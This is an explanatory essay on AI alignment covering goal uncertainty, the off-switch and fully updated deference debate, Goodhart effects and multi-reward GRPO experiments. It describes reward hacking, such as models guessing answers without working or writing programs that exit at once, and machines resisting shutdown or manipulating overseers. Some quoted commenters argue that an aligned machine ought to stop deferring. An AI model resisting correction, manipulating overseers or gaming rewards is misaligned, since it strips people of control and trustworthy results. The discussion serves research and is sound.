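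The machine knows what the owners want, and they couldn't do better themselves with the same budget. If they doubled the budget, it would provide eight of the ten factors, and with two and a half times the budget it would provide them all. Until the budget covers all ten, tiny differences in value determine which factors the owners lose. If swimming is the fourth most valuable factor, at 1.01 points, and frogs are the fifth, at 0.99, swimming gets a quarter of the budget and the frogs get nothing.

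Factors can also drop out when returns diminish from the start. Suppose spending a share b of the budget on clear water is worth ln(1 + b) points, and spending the same share on frogs is worth w × ln(1 + b). If all the money goes to clear water, the last of it earns points at a rate of ½ per unit of budget, while the first money spent on frogs would earn them at a rate of w. The machine therefore spends nothing on frogs if w is below ½. With square-root returns this never happens, because the first money spent on a factor earns points at an unlimited rate.

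A utility function that multiplies its factors gives the machine a reason to keep all of them above zero. If each factor's score is its share of the budget, a machine that multiplies ten scores will split the budget equally. But in the threshold example the budget can't cover all ten factors, so every plan scores 0 and the machine has no reason to prefer one to another. The machine may also risk losing a factor to get a higher expected score. Two factors at 0.6 each score 0.36, but a 40% chance of both being at 1 and a 60% chance of one being at 0 has an expected score of 0.40. Multiplication also protects only the factors within a single candidate. A machine that is unsure which candidate is right still averages over them, and can give one of them nothing.

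### A robot that stays on the left

Neglect of this kind looks like a case of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to fail once people turn them into targets. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth traces the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that some apparent examples of the law are good decisions.

The post describes a robot on a short row of squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. One candidate reward gives 1 point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for every turn on the right square. The robot is 50.1% sure that the left reward is the true one, and it cannot learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

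Over 1,000 turns, ignoring the time it takes to get there, this is worth 501 on average. If the robot kept walking back and forth, it would spend half its turns on the centre square and a quarter at each end, which is worth only 250. It could also spend the first half of its time on the left and the second half on the right, for an average of almost 500. So the robot abandons the reward on the right entirely to gain an average of about one point over 1,000 turns.

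Yet an agent that cared only about the right square would have approved this policy in advance. If it knew that the robot would slightly favour one reward, and that each was equally likely to be the favourite, it would have a 50% chance of getting all 1,000 turns. That is an average of 500, twice what it would get from a robot that walked back and forth. It would object only after learning that the robot favoured the other reward.

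Armstrong concludes that if the robot's behaviour still seems wrong, this is because we know something about our own goals that the example leaves out.

### What would change the robot's choice

We might know, for example, that our goals have diminishing returns. Suppose that once the robot has spent n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1. The reward declines slowly and is still about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. Armstrong adds a small chance that the experiment ends on any given turn, so that the robot doesn't put off one of the squares indefinitely. The best policy is then to keep returning to both squares for as long as the experiment lasts, however improbable one of the rewards is.

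But the robot may take a long time to go for the less probable reward. Ignoring the time it takes to cross, a robot that is 90% sure of the left reward first goes right after about 3,000 turns. If the experiment has a 0.1% chance of ending each turn, the robot has only about a 5% chance of getting that far. A robot that is 99% sure would wait more than 10⁴² turns. Diminishing returns therefore rule out total neglect in principle, but in practice the result depends on how fast they diminish. An Alignment Newsletter summary, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah posted under *When Goodharting is optimal*, says this seems especially hard to predict.

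The result also changes if one place can serve both rewards. Armstrong adds two shared squares. One pays 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and the other pays the reverse. On the first of these the robot expects

0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60

per turn, compared with 0.501 on the left square, so it settles there. It wouldn't move to the left square until it was 62.5% sure of the left reward. A robot that looked only at the most probable reward would miss this and go straight to the left square.

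If one reward can gain at the other's expense, the robot may leave the other worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose a square gives 1.5 per turn under the left reward and −0.1 under the right. The robot expects 0.70 per turn there and never leaves, even if the right reward is the true one. An agent that cared only about the right reward would still have approved in advance, because an equal chance of 1.5 and −0.1 averages 0.7. Armstrong thinks this case matters most if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

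So far both rewards have been equally easy to earn. If the right reward is harder to earn, so that a turn on the right square earns only 0.1, the robot won't go right until it is about 91% sure that this reward is the true one. Armstrong expects this to happen often when a robot has many candidate rewards, because some will be easy by chance. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. If a hundred equally likely candidates needed the same resources, the robot would pursue the easiest one, which has a 99% chance of being the wrong goal.

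Rescaling each reward by the most the robot could earn under it solves this particular problem, as it did for paperclips and staples. Armstrong adds that none of the standard ways to rescale is ideal, since each introduces small distortions.

Even after rescaling, the robot will neglect the true goal if it considers that goal improbable. An agent that cared about the right square approved of the robot's policy only because that square had an even chance of being the favourite. Human values are probably complicated, and many learning methods favour simple explanations. Suppose a method halves a goal's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A true goal that needs ten more bits than a crude substitute then starts with about a thousandth of the substitute's probability. In the park, where each of the owners' remarks has a 60% chance of supporting the true goal, the robot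 would need 18 more remarks for the true goal than for the substitute before it preferred the true goal.

If the true goal isn't among the candidates, no number of remarks will be enough. Armstrong calls this probably the most important problem in the area. Designers who expect this problem would have to make the true goal more probable or, as a second best, force the robot to treat the candidates more fairly than expected utility requires.

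Shah points out in a comment on the post that all of this assumes the robot can't learn. If it could find out for certain in ten turns which reward was right, it would expect 990 points instead of 501, and settling on the left at once would be a serious mistake. Armstrong agrees. But the assumption does hold for a fully updated machine, such as the landscaping machine that was 88% sure of the lake, because it has stopped learning.

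### Factors that the designers left out

In these examples, the agent usually gives the neglected factor or reward some weight, so a bigger budget or better evidence can lead the agent to pursue it. Neither will help if the designers have left a factor out altogether.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. This goal is called a proxy because it stands in for what the person wants. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value. Their first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy has its lowest possible value there. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and spending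 the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

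Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system increases revenue and engagement, first by using spare resources and then by taking resources from diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20, when all four values are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, so the designers are worse off than when they started.

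Uncertainty about the goal doesn't prevent this if every candidate goal leaves out the same factor, just as it didn't help the owners who wanted a football ground.

### When does leaving something out do harm?

A feature can fall to its minimum without much harm if it hardly matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of utility, the states that reach that level with the available resources must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or lowers utility below that level. If the condition holds, the robot will end up below any given level of utility, provided that some missing feature can fall far enough.

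Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong, and uses an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure, so that the proxy is happiness alone, the robot ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

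If the world starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, this is a clear loss. But if it starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, people end up slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee harm. The theorem establishes only that the harm would be great if beauty could fall far enough. If beauty's lowest value were −10, for instance, the robot would give up ten more units of it to gain about 0.07 of happiness.

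The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. The cost function alone sets no lower limit on the features, so the feasible states extend downward without limit. If utility can't fall below some level, all of these states have at least that utility, and they don't form a compact set. Yet Neth shows that compressing true utility in the example into the range from 0 to 1, while keeping the ranking of states, doesn't change the result. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and the robot still ends up in the corner.

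Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- **Minimal Balance:** in any state where true utility is as high as possible, at least one of the missing features is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one missing feature is above its minimum today, and any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today.

Given the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that a robot that fully maximises the proxy won't reach the best state, and Actual Balance implies that the robot will leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, while Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). People need to know only which states are best for Minimal Balance, and only which states are better than others for Actual Balance, so neither condition requires exact measurements of utility.

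These conditions separate harmful cases from harmless ones better, but they come close to assuming the conclusion. If a feature will fall to its minimum, and this would be worse than today, the harm follows in one step. The argument therefore depends on whether Actual Balance holds in a particular case. Neth thinks it often will, because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may at first do better research, but will eventually flood journals with variations on the same paper, and no number of these would make up for their insignificance. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this would happen.

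The example also shows how a left-out factor differs from one that the agent chooses to drop. Maximising happiness alone scores 2.4 points less than the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 points to measure beauty and include it. If the limit on resources rises from 20 to 40, the best total rises to 8.6, but the robot reaches only 5.3, so the loss grows to 3.4. In the lake with ten factors, by contrast, a bigger budget reduced the number of factors that the machine dropped.

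### Stopping in time

In the recommendation example, the designers would have got the best possible result by stopping the system at the right moment. Most of the remedies try something similar.

One remedy is to make the system leave the missing features alone. If it kept diversity and well-being at 6 each, it would raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard, since the system would have to protect a large set of features that nobody has listed.

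Designers could also keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. In their example the lowest features are the most sensitive, so revenue and engagement make a good proxy until all four values reach 5. They prove that maximising the most sensitive features improves true utility at first, if the robot doesn't waste resources. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the robot keeps the other features constant, the process ends at the best possible state. Neth replies that this would require someone to measure every feature and how much it matters, and that anyone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

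Neth's "chill optimization" is less demanding. People let the machine maximise the best proxy they have, watch whether things get better or worse, and stop it if things get worse. Then they look for a better proxy. Neth notes that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests a similar strategy of early stopping. Chill optimization may not lead to the best state, and it fails if the harm appears only after a delay or if people can't tell what is causing it.

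Both approaches also assume that the machine will let people stop or redirect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, as does Neth. People would most need to stop a machine whose goal is incomplete, but these remedies for an incomplete goal depend on the deference that Yudkowsky's argument calls into question.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers whether an agent could itself guard against the problem if it knows that its proxy may be wrong. If the agent thinks that errors in either direction are equally likely, they cancel out, and it maximises the proxy anyway. But if it also knows that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel out, and it has a reason to do something else. A nail factory machine whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal would then have a reason not to turn all the world's metal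 into them.

A commenter on the post objects that the agent knows only that one particular policy is bad, so it might choose a different one that also produces vast amounts of metal. Another commenter points out that the agent can't work out from this knowledge when to stop. If resources are already fully in use, even the first step may do harm, but if the factor that the designers left out is worth less than the one in the proxy, the agent should never stop. To know which is true, the agent would need to know about the missing factor.

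Neither objection applies to an agent that merely has consistent preferences, but consistency does not solve the problem either. Neth observes that it guarantees only that the agent maximises some utility function, and that function could lead it to kill everyone.

### Models trained on several rewards

Neth mentions another remedy, which is to use several proxies and make sure the machine does well on all of them. The machine could still neglect a factor that nobody measures. Recent experiments with language models show that training can neglect even factors that designers measure.

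These experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or variants of it. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average total, divides the result by the spread of the totals, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A version of Meta's Llama model improved its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It sometimes wrote simple English instead of Japanese. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time.

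This happened because readability scores varied more between answers than accuracy scores did, so they had more influence on the total. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their correlations with the total are 0.98 and 0.20, and training mostly follows the first. When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its spread before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69, accuracy rose to 0.66, and the judge preferred the new translations 69% of the time. This is a practical version of the rescaling that Armstrong recommends.

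They also tried adding a factor that the rewards had left out. When they used ordinary GRPO to train Llama to translate into Chinese, 69% of its output was not in Chinese. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language reduced this to about 1%.

Rescaling is less effective when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (short chunks of text). In one model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first and then recovered. A larger model initially solved 55% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition, but exceeded the length limit on 86% of its attempts. Training with GRPO cut the overlong answers to 2%, but accuracy fell to 50%. Reducing the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or half barely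 changed the share of overlong answers.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers and rescaled each reward separately. Accuracy rose to 58%, and 12% of answers exceeded the length limit. Making the easy reward depend on the hard one therefore did more than changing the weights.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. They trained the model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, rewarding it separately for correct answers and for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows how it performed on new problems.

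| Reward used in training | Problems solved at least once in four tries | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness weighted 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Each rescaled, then added | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| The smaller of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
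| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With four of these reward schemes, the model learned to guess an answer without any working. Guessing earns the brevity reward every time and the correctness reward about a fifth of the time.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified choice between two ways of answering. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while careful work is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. The two rewards add up to 1.10 on average for the guess and 1.01 for careful work. The researchers prove that, in this model, training on the sum eliminates careful answers, even if they are more common at the start. As with Armstrong's robot, a small difference in the total is enough to make the agent give up almost all of one goal. An agent that maximised the sum would also choose the guess, so the reward is at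 fault here.

In two rows of the table, though, the training is at fault. When each reward is 0 or 1, the smaller of the two equals their product, so maximising it should protect both factors. The model trained on it gave answers that were both correct and short 20.5% of the time, but the model in the last row did so 33.2% of the time and would have scored higher on the product. The same is true of the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, where the guesses earn about 0.28 and the model in the last row would earn at least 0.33.

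The weighted reward's result is partly explained by GRPO dividing by the spread of rewards in each group. If none of the answers in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and after the division 0.1 counts for as much as 1 would. Giving brevity a low weight therefore makes no difference on hard problems. In another test, Li and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for negative answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but nearly all of the model's answers ended up negative with every weight they tried.

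The models in these experiments are small, and Li and colleagues designed some of the extra rewards to be easy to exploit. However, they saw similar failures in other models and in programming tasks. When they rewarded a model for writing programs that finish within three milliseconds, it learned to write programs that exit immediately without solving the problem.

Li and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, gives nothing for a wrong answer, half credit for a correct but long one and full credit for a correct and short one. To decide which reward should come first, they train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least. In all their tests, this was correctness. But the method needs one reward that matters more than the rest, which the owners of the lake with ten equal factors wouldn't have. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when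 several rewards are equally important.

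## Is there still a problem if the machine can learn the right goal?

In these examples, most of the machines that do harm by resisting shutdown have a wrong or incomplete goal. Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that the problem is the wrong goal and has little to do with deference.

As Vendrov reads Yudkowsky's worked example, people's true goal isn't one of the machine's three candidates, so the machine gives it a probability of zero. If the true goal were a candidate, the machine would refuse to shut down because it expected to achieve more of that goal than people would by themselves. People would gain from its refusal unless that expectation was mistaken, and more capable machines should make fewer mistakes.

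The landscaping machine expected 0.72 from resisting its owners and 0.6 from shutting down. If a hundred parks had machines like this, and the machines' beliefs were accurate, the owners would get 0.72 on average. About 16 parks would end up with the wrong landscape, and their owners could do nothing about it, but as a group the owners would be better off than if every machine had shut down.

Suppose that some of the owners want a football ground, a goal to which the machines assign zero probability. A lake or a meadow is worth nothing to these owners, while the rest still gain. Resistance lowers the average only if more than one owner in six wants a football ground. But if an unwanted lake were worth −10 to them instead of 0, about one in ninety would be enough. For a designer with a single machine to switch on, the same thresholds apply to the chance that the true goal is missing from the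 machine's list. If the worst outcome is worse, the designer can accept less risk of this.

Vendrov considers two reasons why a very capable machine might still hold mistaken beliefs. Its code might contain a bug, but that is a danger for almost every approach to AI safety. Developers might also select machines that get things done, even if their beliefs are less accurate. Vendrov reads the core argument of Russell's *Human Compatible* as saying that researchers should improve machines' reasoning about uncertainty first, and accepts that this may prove impractical.

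A reader objected that the meta-utility function partly determines what counts as a mistake. A machine that gives the goal of a football ground zero probability isn't reasoning badly when it ignores that goal, and a more capable version would ignore it too. Greater capability should help a machine find the water main under the park, but it won't necessarily correct an error about which goals are possible.

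### How much probability does the true goal need?

Russell's diagnosis on Astral Codex Ten is close to Vendrov's. In Alexander's story, the machine is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. Russell replied that this could happen only if the prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. The story would then repeat the familiar point that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He has in mind a weak prior, which spreads probability over many goals and narrows gradually as evidence comes in.

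Yudkowsky's answer holds even if the machine is still uncertain. The landscaping machine stopped listening after 23 remarks because it expected to lose more than it gained by hearing others, and it could foresee this from the start. He fears that, for any learning rule anyone can currently state, the average of the machine's beliefs when it stops listening will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He gave no proof of this in the exchange.

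Because gathering evidence uses up some of the park's value, a machine may fail to learn the right goal even if it gives that goal a probability above zero. Suppose the landscaping machine gives a football ground a probability of one in a million, and the owners are 1.5 times as likely to make a remark favouring a goal if that goal is their true one. The machine would need to hear 35 more remarks for a football ground than against it before it thought a football ground more likely than not. Each remark uses up half a percent of the park's value, so even 35 remarks would use up 17.5%. The machine has no reason to give up that much to test a one-in-a-million possibility, so it will choose between a lake and a meadow and start digging.

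Stronger evidence could still change the machine's estimate. Suppose the owners showed it plans for a football ground, and it judged that they were a thousand times more likely to do this if they wanted one than if they didn't. The odds that they wanted one would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make the odds even.

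A forum commenter who rejects Yudkowsky's argument relies on evidence of this kind. If people are clearly frightened, and not just confused, their attempt to shut the machine down might provide about 30 bits of evidence that it has made a mistake. This means the attempt would be roughly a billion times more likely if the machine had made a mistake than if it hadn't. The commenter argues that even a fully updated machine should then suspect it is missing a hypothesis and think of new ones.

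Evidence that favoured a football ground by a billion to one would raise its probability from one in a million to 99.9%. But if the machine had given it a probability of zero, the same evidence would leave it at zero, because a billion times zero is zero. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how a machine should add goals to its list, or what probability to give them. Designers would have to write another rule for that, and the machine could then discover only the goals that this rule could produce.

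The same gap limits Russell's reply that people can veto "keep observing" like any other plan. If they veto it because of a goal that isn't on the machine's list, the machine will look for another explanation.

### How near is a near miss?

Russell also asks what would happen if the true goal were missing from the list but a very similar one were on it. Suppose the similar goal is "0.1% different", meaning that a machine maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. People would probably do far worse without the machine's help. In the park example, the owners would get 0.999 with the machine and 0.6 without it, so they would be foolish to switch it off.

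Alexander had written that the argument for resistance applies equally to a goal that is 1% or 0.1% wrong. This is compatible with Russell's reply, because such a machine still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, but people would hardly ever want to switch it off.

However, Russell measures the difference by its result, but designers would have to judge it from what the machine had learned. Suppose the owners want a thousand things from their park and the machine has learned 999 of them. If the things are equally valuable and the owners' utility function adds them up, the owners lose at most 0.1% of the value. If the function multiplies them and the machine lets the missing one fall to zero, the owners lose everything.

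One forum commenter asks why uncertainty should make this safer. If a powerful machine maximising a slightly wrong utility function can go badly wrong, so might one maximising a weighted mixture of slightly wrong functions. The machine will investigate for a while, but its evidence may not be enough to tell some of the candidate functions apart, and it will then maximise their mixture.

The mixture can be safer if the candidates have different errors, because these can cancel out, but it can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose that ten factors matter equally, and that the machine has ten equally likely candidates, each of which leaves out a different factor. In the average of the candidates, every factor has nine-tenths of its proper weight. Reducing all the weights by the same proportion doesn't change any choice, so the machine behaves exactly as it should, even though all its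 candidates are wrong. But if all ten leave out the same factor, its weight in the average is zero. Candidates that come from one learning rule may well share its errors.

Alexander had also suggested that uncertainty only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to get the rules for learning human preferences right. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving that it works is real progress even before anyone has written down the root. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doubts that anyone knows such a rule. The comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no equally simple check on what a machine has learned about human values.

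### Aligned but not correctable

Even if somebody found the right rule, Yudkowsky's objection would still apply, because the result would be a good sovereign and not a machine that people could correct.

Rohin Shah agrees about the result but writes, in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), that the problem of fully updated deference isn't very compelling. Shah argues that if designers could get the prior and the interpretation of evidence right, it would be fine for a machine to maximise expected utility, even though this "aligned but not corrigible" machine would prevent people from shutting it down.

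Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version of this distinction. They call a machine shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- It makes sure that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse.
- Shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

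Such a machine provably never leaves the person worse off on average than she would be under a neutral baseline. She stops it when she expects letting it run to be worse than shutting it down, and shutting it down is harmless.

A machine is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever its user's values require it to, regardless of what she has told it to do. In one example, a chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to stop. It could work out what she really wants, manipulate her into giving the wrong instruction, and then do the opposite. This chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should, but the user has no real control over it.

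Shutdown alignment fails if the machine is wrong about the person's values. Shutdown instructability doesn't require the machine to be right about them, but it does require somebody to supervise the machine constantly, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical.

The forum commenter who wrote about 30 bits of evidence goes further than Shah and argues that a machine that has learned human values ought to stop deferring. On this view, Yudkowsky's standard is impossible to meet because it would require a rational agent to let people change their minds and the agent's indefinitely, never concluding that they were confused or untruthful. The commenter adds that the machine will keep listening if people correct it only when they have good reason.

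Milli and colleagues found that the best robot always obeys a person who never gives a wrong order, which fits this view. Carey objects that the fault may lie in the robot's own model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It could be either, because a machine with a good model will conclude that a confused owner has made a mistake, but a machine with a bad model may conclude the same about a sensible owner. Someone who sees a machine refuse to stop can't necessarily tell which case it is.

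A machine could also be right about people's welfare and still take away their control. *The Veto Variable* argues that a machine with a correct welfare goal has no reason to destroy the people whose welfare it values. But if it regards its goal as settled, it may have a reason to make them less likely to override it, and it could do this without hurting anybody. Suppose it adds up the welfare of a billion people, a hundred of whom oversee it. Even if manipulating those hundred made them miserable, this would affect only one ten-millionth of the population.

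Vendrov could reply that people value having a say, so the true goal includes it. The machine would then count people's loss of control as a harm, but the true goal would also be harder to learn. A machine that had discovered everything that makes people healthy and content could still have the wrong goal if it had not learned that they value having a say.

### When the machine misreads the evidence

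Shah gives different reasons for doubting that uncertainty is enough. One is that it seems hard to write down a probability distribution over utility functions that is sure to give the true one more than a trivial probability. Another is that, to update its beliefs, the machine needs to know how likely each observation would be under each candidate utility function. Shah points out that these likelihoods are not facts about the world that the machine could discover, so designers have to choose them, and nothing guarantees that they choose well.

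Alexander gives the example of writing the article, which involved rewriting it several times and occasionally cursing the keyboard. A machine that treated everything people do as a sign of what they want might infer that Alexander wanted to delete drafts and frown. To infer instead that Alexander wanted a good article, it would need some theory of how people make mistakes.

An error of this kind can mislead a machine even if the true goal starts with a high probability. Suppose the park's owners are often sarcastic, so each remark points to the wrong landscape 60% of the time, while the machine assumes that each is right 60% of the time. After 23 remarks, the machine expects to choose the right landscape 84% of the time but does so only 16% of the time. It expects 0.72 from resisting, but the owners get about 0.05. Listening for longer makes the error worse, and after 101 remarks the machine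 would choose the wrong landscape about 98% of the time. Vendrov's condition holds throughout, since the lake and the meadow both start at 50%.

In reply to Shah, michaelcohen is less convinced that choosing these likelihoods is prohibitively hard, but adds two requirements. The machine must not be able to game the rule that turns observations into beliefs, and it must have a fairly good grasp of the true goal by the time it stops gaining much information. Shah thinks "fairly good" would often be enough. For example, a household robot that never finds the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans the house somewhat regularly.

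How much a machine learns from an action also depends on why it thinks the person chose it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the right shape was always among those the robot considered. But if the robot assumed that the person was just building, and was more than two-thirds sure that the tall shape was right, it would build that shape whatever she did.

More time would help this robot. Each block she places at the side doubles the odds of the wide shape. If she wanted the same shape in several separate games, a robot that initially gave it a probability of 1% would give it more than 50% after seven such moves. She can therefore correct the robot eventually, unless the first wrong shape is irreversible.

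Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan had earlier warned against relying on this assumption. They proved that taking human actions literally is more robust when a robot may be wrong about whether people are teaching it. Experiments with human data supported the result.

The table illustrates the trade-off in the block-building game. It gives the share of games that end with the wrong shape, assuming that people want the tall shape in 80% of games and that the robot starts out 80% sure they want it.

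| | Person just builds | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads moves literally | 20% | 20% |
| Robot reads moves as signals | 40% | 0% |

The 40% figure comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to place their block at the side, which they do half the time. The robot takes this as a clear request for the wide shape. Reading moves as signals is therefore better on average only if more than half of people are signalling.

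Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot that looks for signals also has the advantage of responding more to what people do. A person who gets the wrong shape from it can learn to signal and get the right one next time.

### When the machine's model is wrong

In Carey's game, a machine can learn the right fact and still do the wrong thing. The risky action was worth either 2 or −50 to the person, but a machine with the sign error valued it at 2 or 54. Since the safe action was worth only 1, the machine would choose the risky action even after learning which case applied.

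How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If the machine works properly, the person gets 2 when the risky action is good for her and 1 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. If it has the error, she gets 2 or −50, for an average of −24. With an error rate of e, she can therefore expect

1.5 × (1 − e) − 24e = 1.5 − 25.5e.

This is positive if the error rate is below about 5.9%, so she might reasonably use such a machine even without a working off switch. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the error rate would have to be below about 0.06%.

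Carey chose a sign error for simplicity and notes that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble. The theorems that favour deference don't cover these cases, because they assume that the machine draws the right conclusions from its evidence. To rely on the theorems, designers would need a machine that was uncertain about everything that could matter. They would also need approximations free of serious errors, because no machine can reason exactly about every possible world and goal.

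This partly answers Vendrov's point that bugs threaten every approach. Approaches differ in how much must be right for the off switch to work. People need the switch most when other safeguards have failed, so Carey would prefer it to depend on one small module that engineers can verify separately, rather than on the machine's entire prior and reward function.

Milli and colleagues tested a different error, in which the robot is wrong about which features of an action people care about. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions and thinks people care only about speed. The best action must then be the fastest or the slowest, depending on whether it believes people like or dislike speed, so an order to take any of the other eight looks like a mistake. But if the robot considers nine or more unrelated features, each of the ten actions will normally be the best one under some weighting of those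 features, so the robot can make sense of any order.

Their simulation results fit this explanation. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right model, and eventually gained as much from its independence as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

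This supports Russell's preference for a broad prior, at least when designers can think of the relevant features. For features they miss, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period. The robot obeys every order for a while and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. With a good model, a robot of the kind they simulated should follow nearly all of them. If it would have followed fewer, it probably lacks some features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped robots with missing features and didn't hinder the others.

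Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. Its model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. Whenever the person chooses the good one, the robot observes exactly what it predicted. After the trial, when the robot acts by itself, it does the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The test can't reveal the error because it relies on the same faulty categories as the robot's model.

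More recent work does not resolve this difficulty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But its example assumes that the person and the robot both know the prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in real applications.

### Does the learning rule have to be right in the end?

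Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Vendrov by distinguishing whether uncertainty is useful from whether it lets designers avoid a harder problem. Once a machine has all the evidence, its behaviour depends on the rule that turned the evidence into beliefs. Designers therefore need a rule that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think finding such a rule is very difficult, and hope that corrigibility will let them avoid having to. Christiano considers the problem of fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty won't let them avoid it.

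Vendrov largely accepted this and thought the remaining disagreement might be about teaching. Vendrov suggested that showing people directly how wrong models of human behaviour cause trouble would be clearer than arguing that uncertainty fails to produce corrigibility.

Christiano sees some room for optimism if the limit is far away. He reports that Russell, in conversation, accepted that inferring human goals may be hard in the limit. Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that there is always a learning rule good enough that people are happy for machines to act on its best guess. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a stopgap for a brief period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. Vendrov agrees that even a stopgap would be valuable, because it would let people use more capable machines safely and give them more time for research.

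Keeping up would mean replacing the learning rules in existing machines as better ones became available. But the landscaping machine had a reason to stop its owners from adding football grounds to its list. Russell's hope therefore seems to require that each machine either is too weak to resist an update or regards the update as an improvement. A machine could regard a new rule as an improvement if the rule only made it better at distinguishing between goals it already considers, but this is much less likely if the rule adds a goal that the old one excluded.

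One reader wondered why anyone would put a good prior into a powerful agent, when designers could first use the prior to learn human preferences and inspect the result before giving the agent any power. Someone answered in the same discussion that designers should certainly do this as far as they can, but that they are unlikely to learn everything in advance, so the machine should keep some uncertainty when they deploy it.

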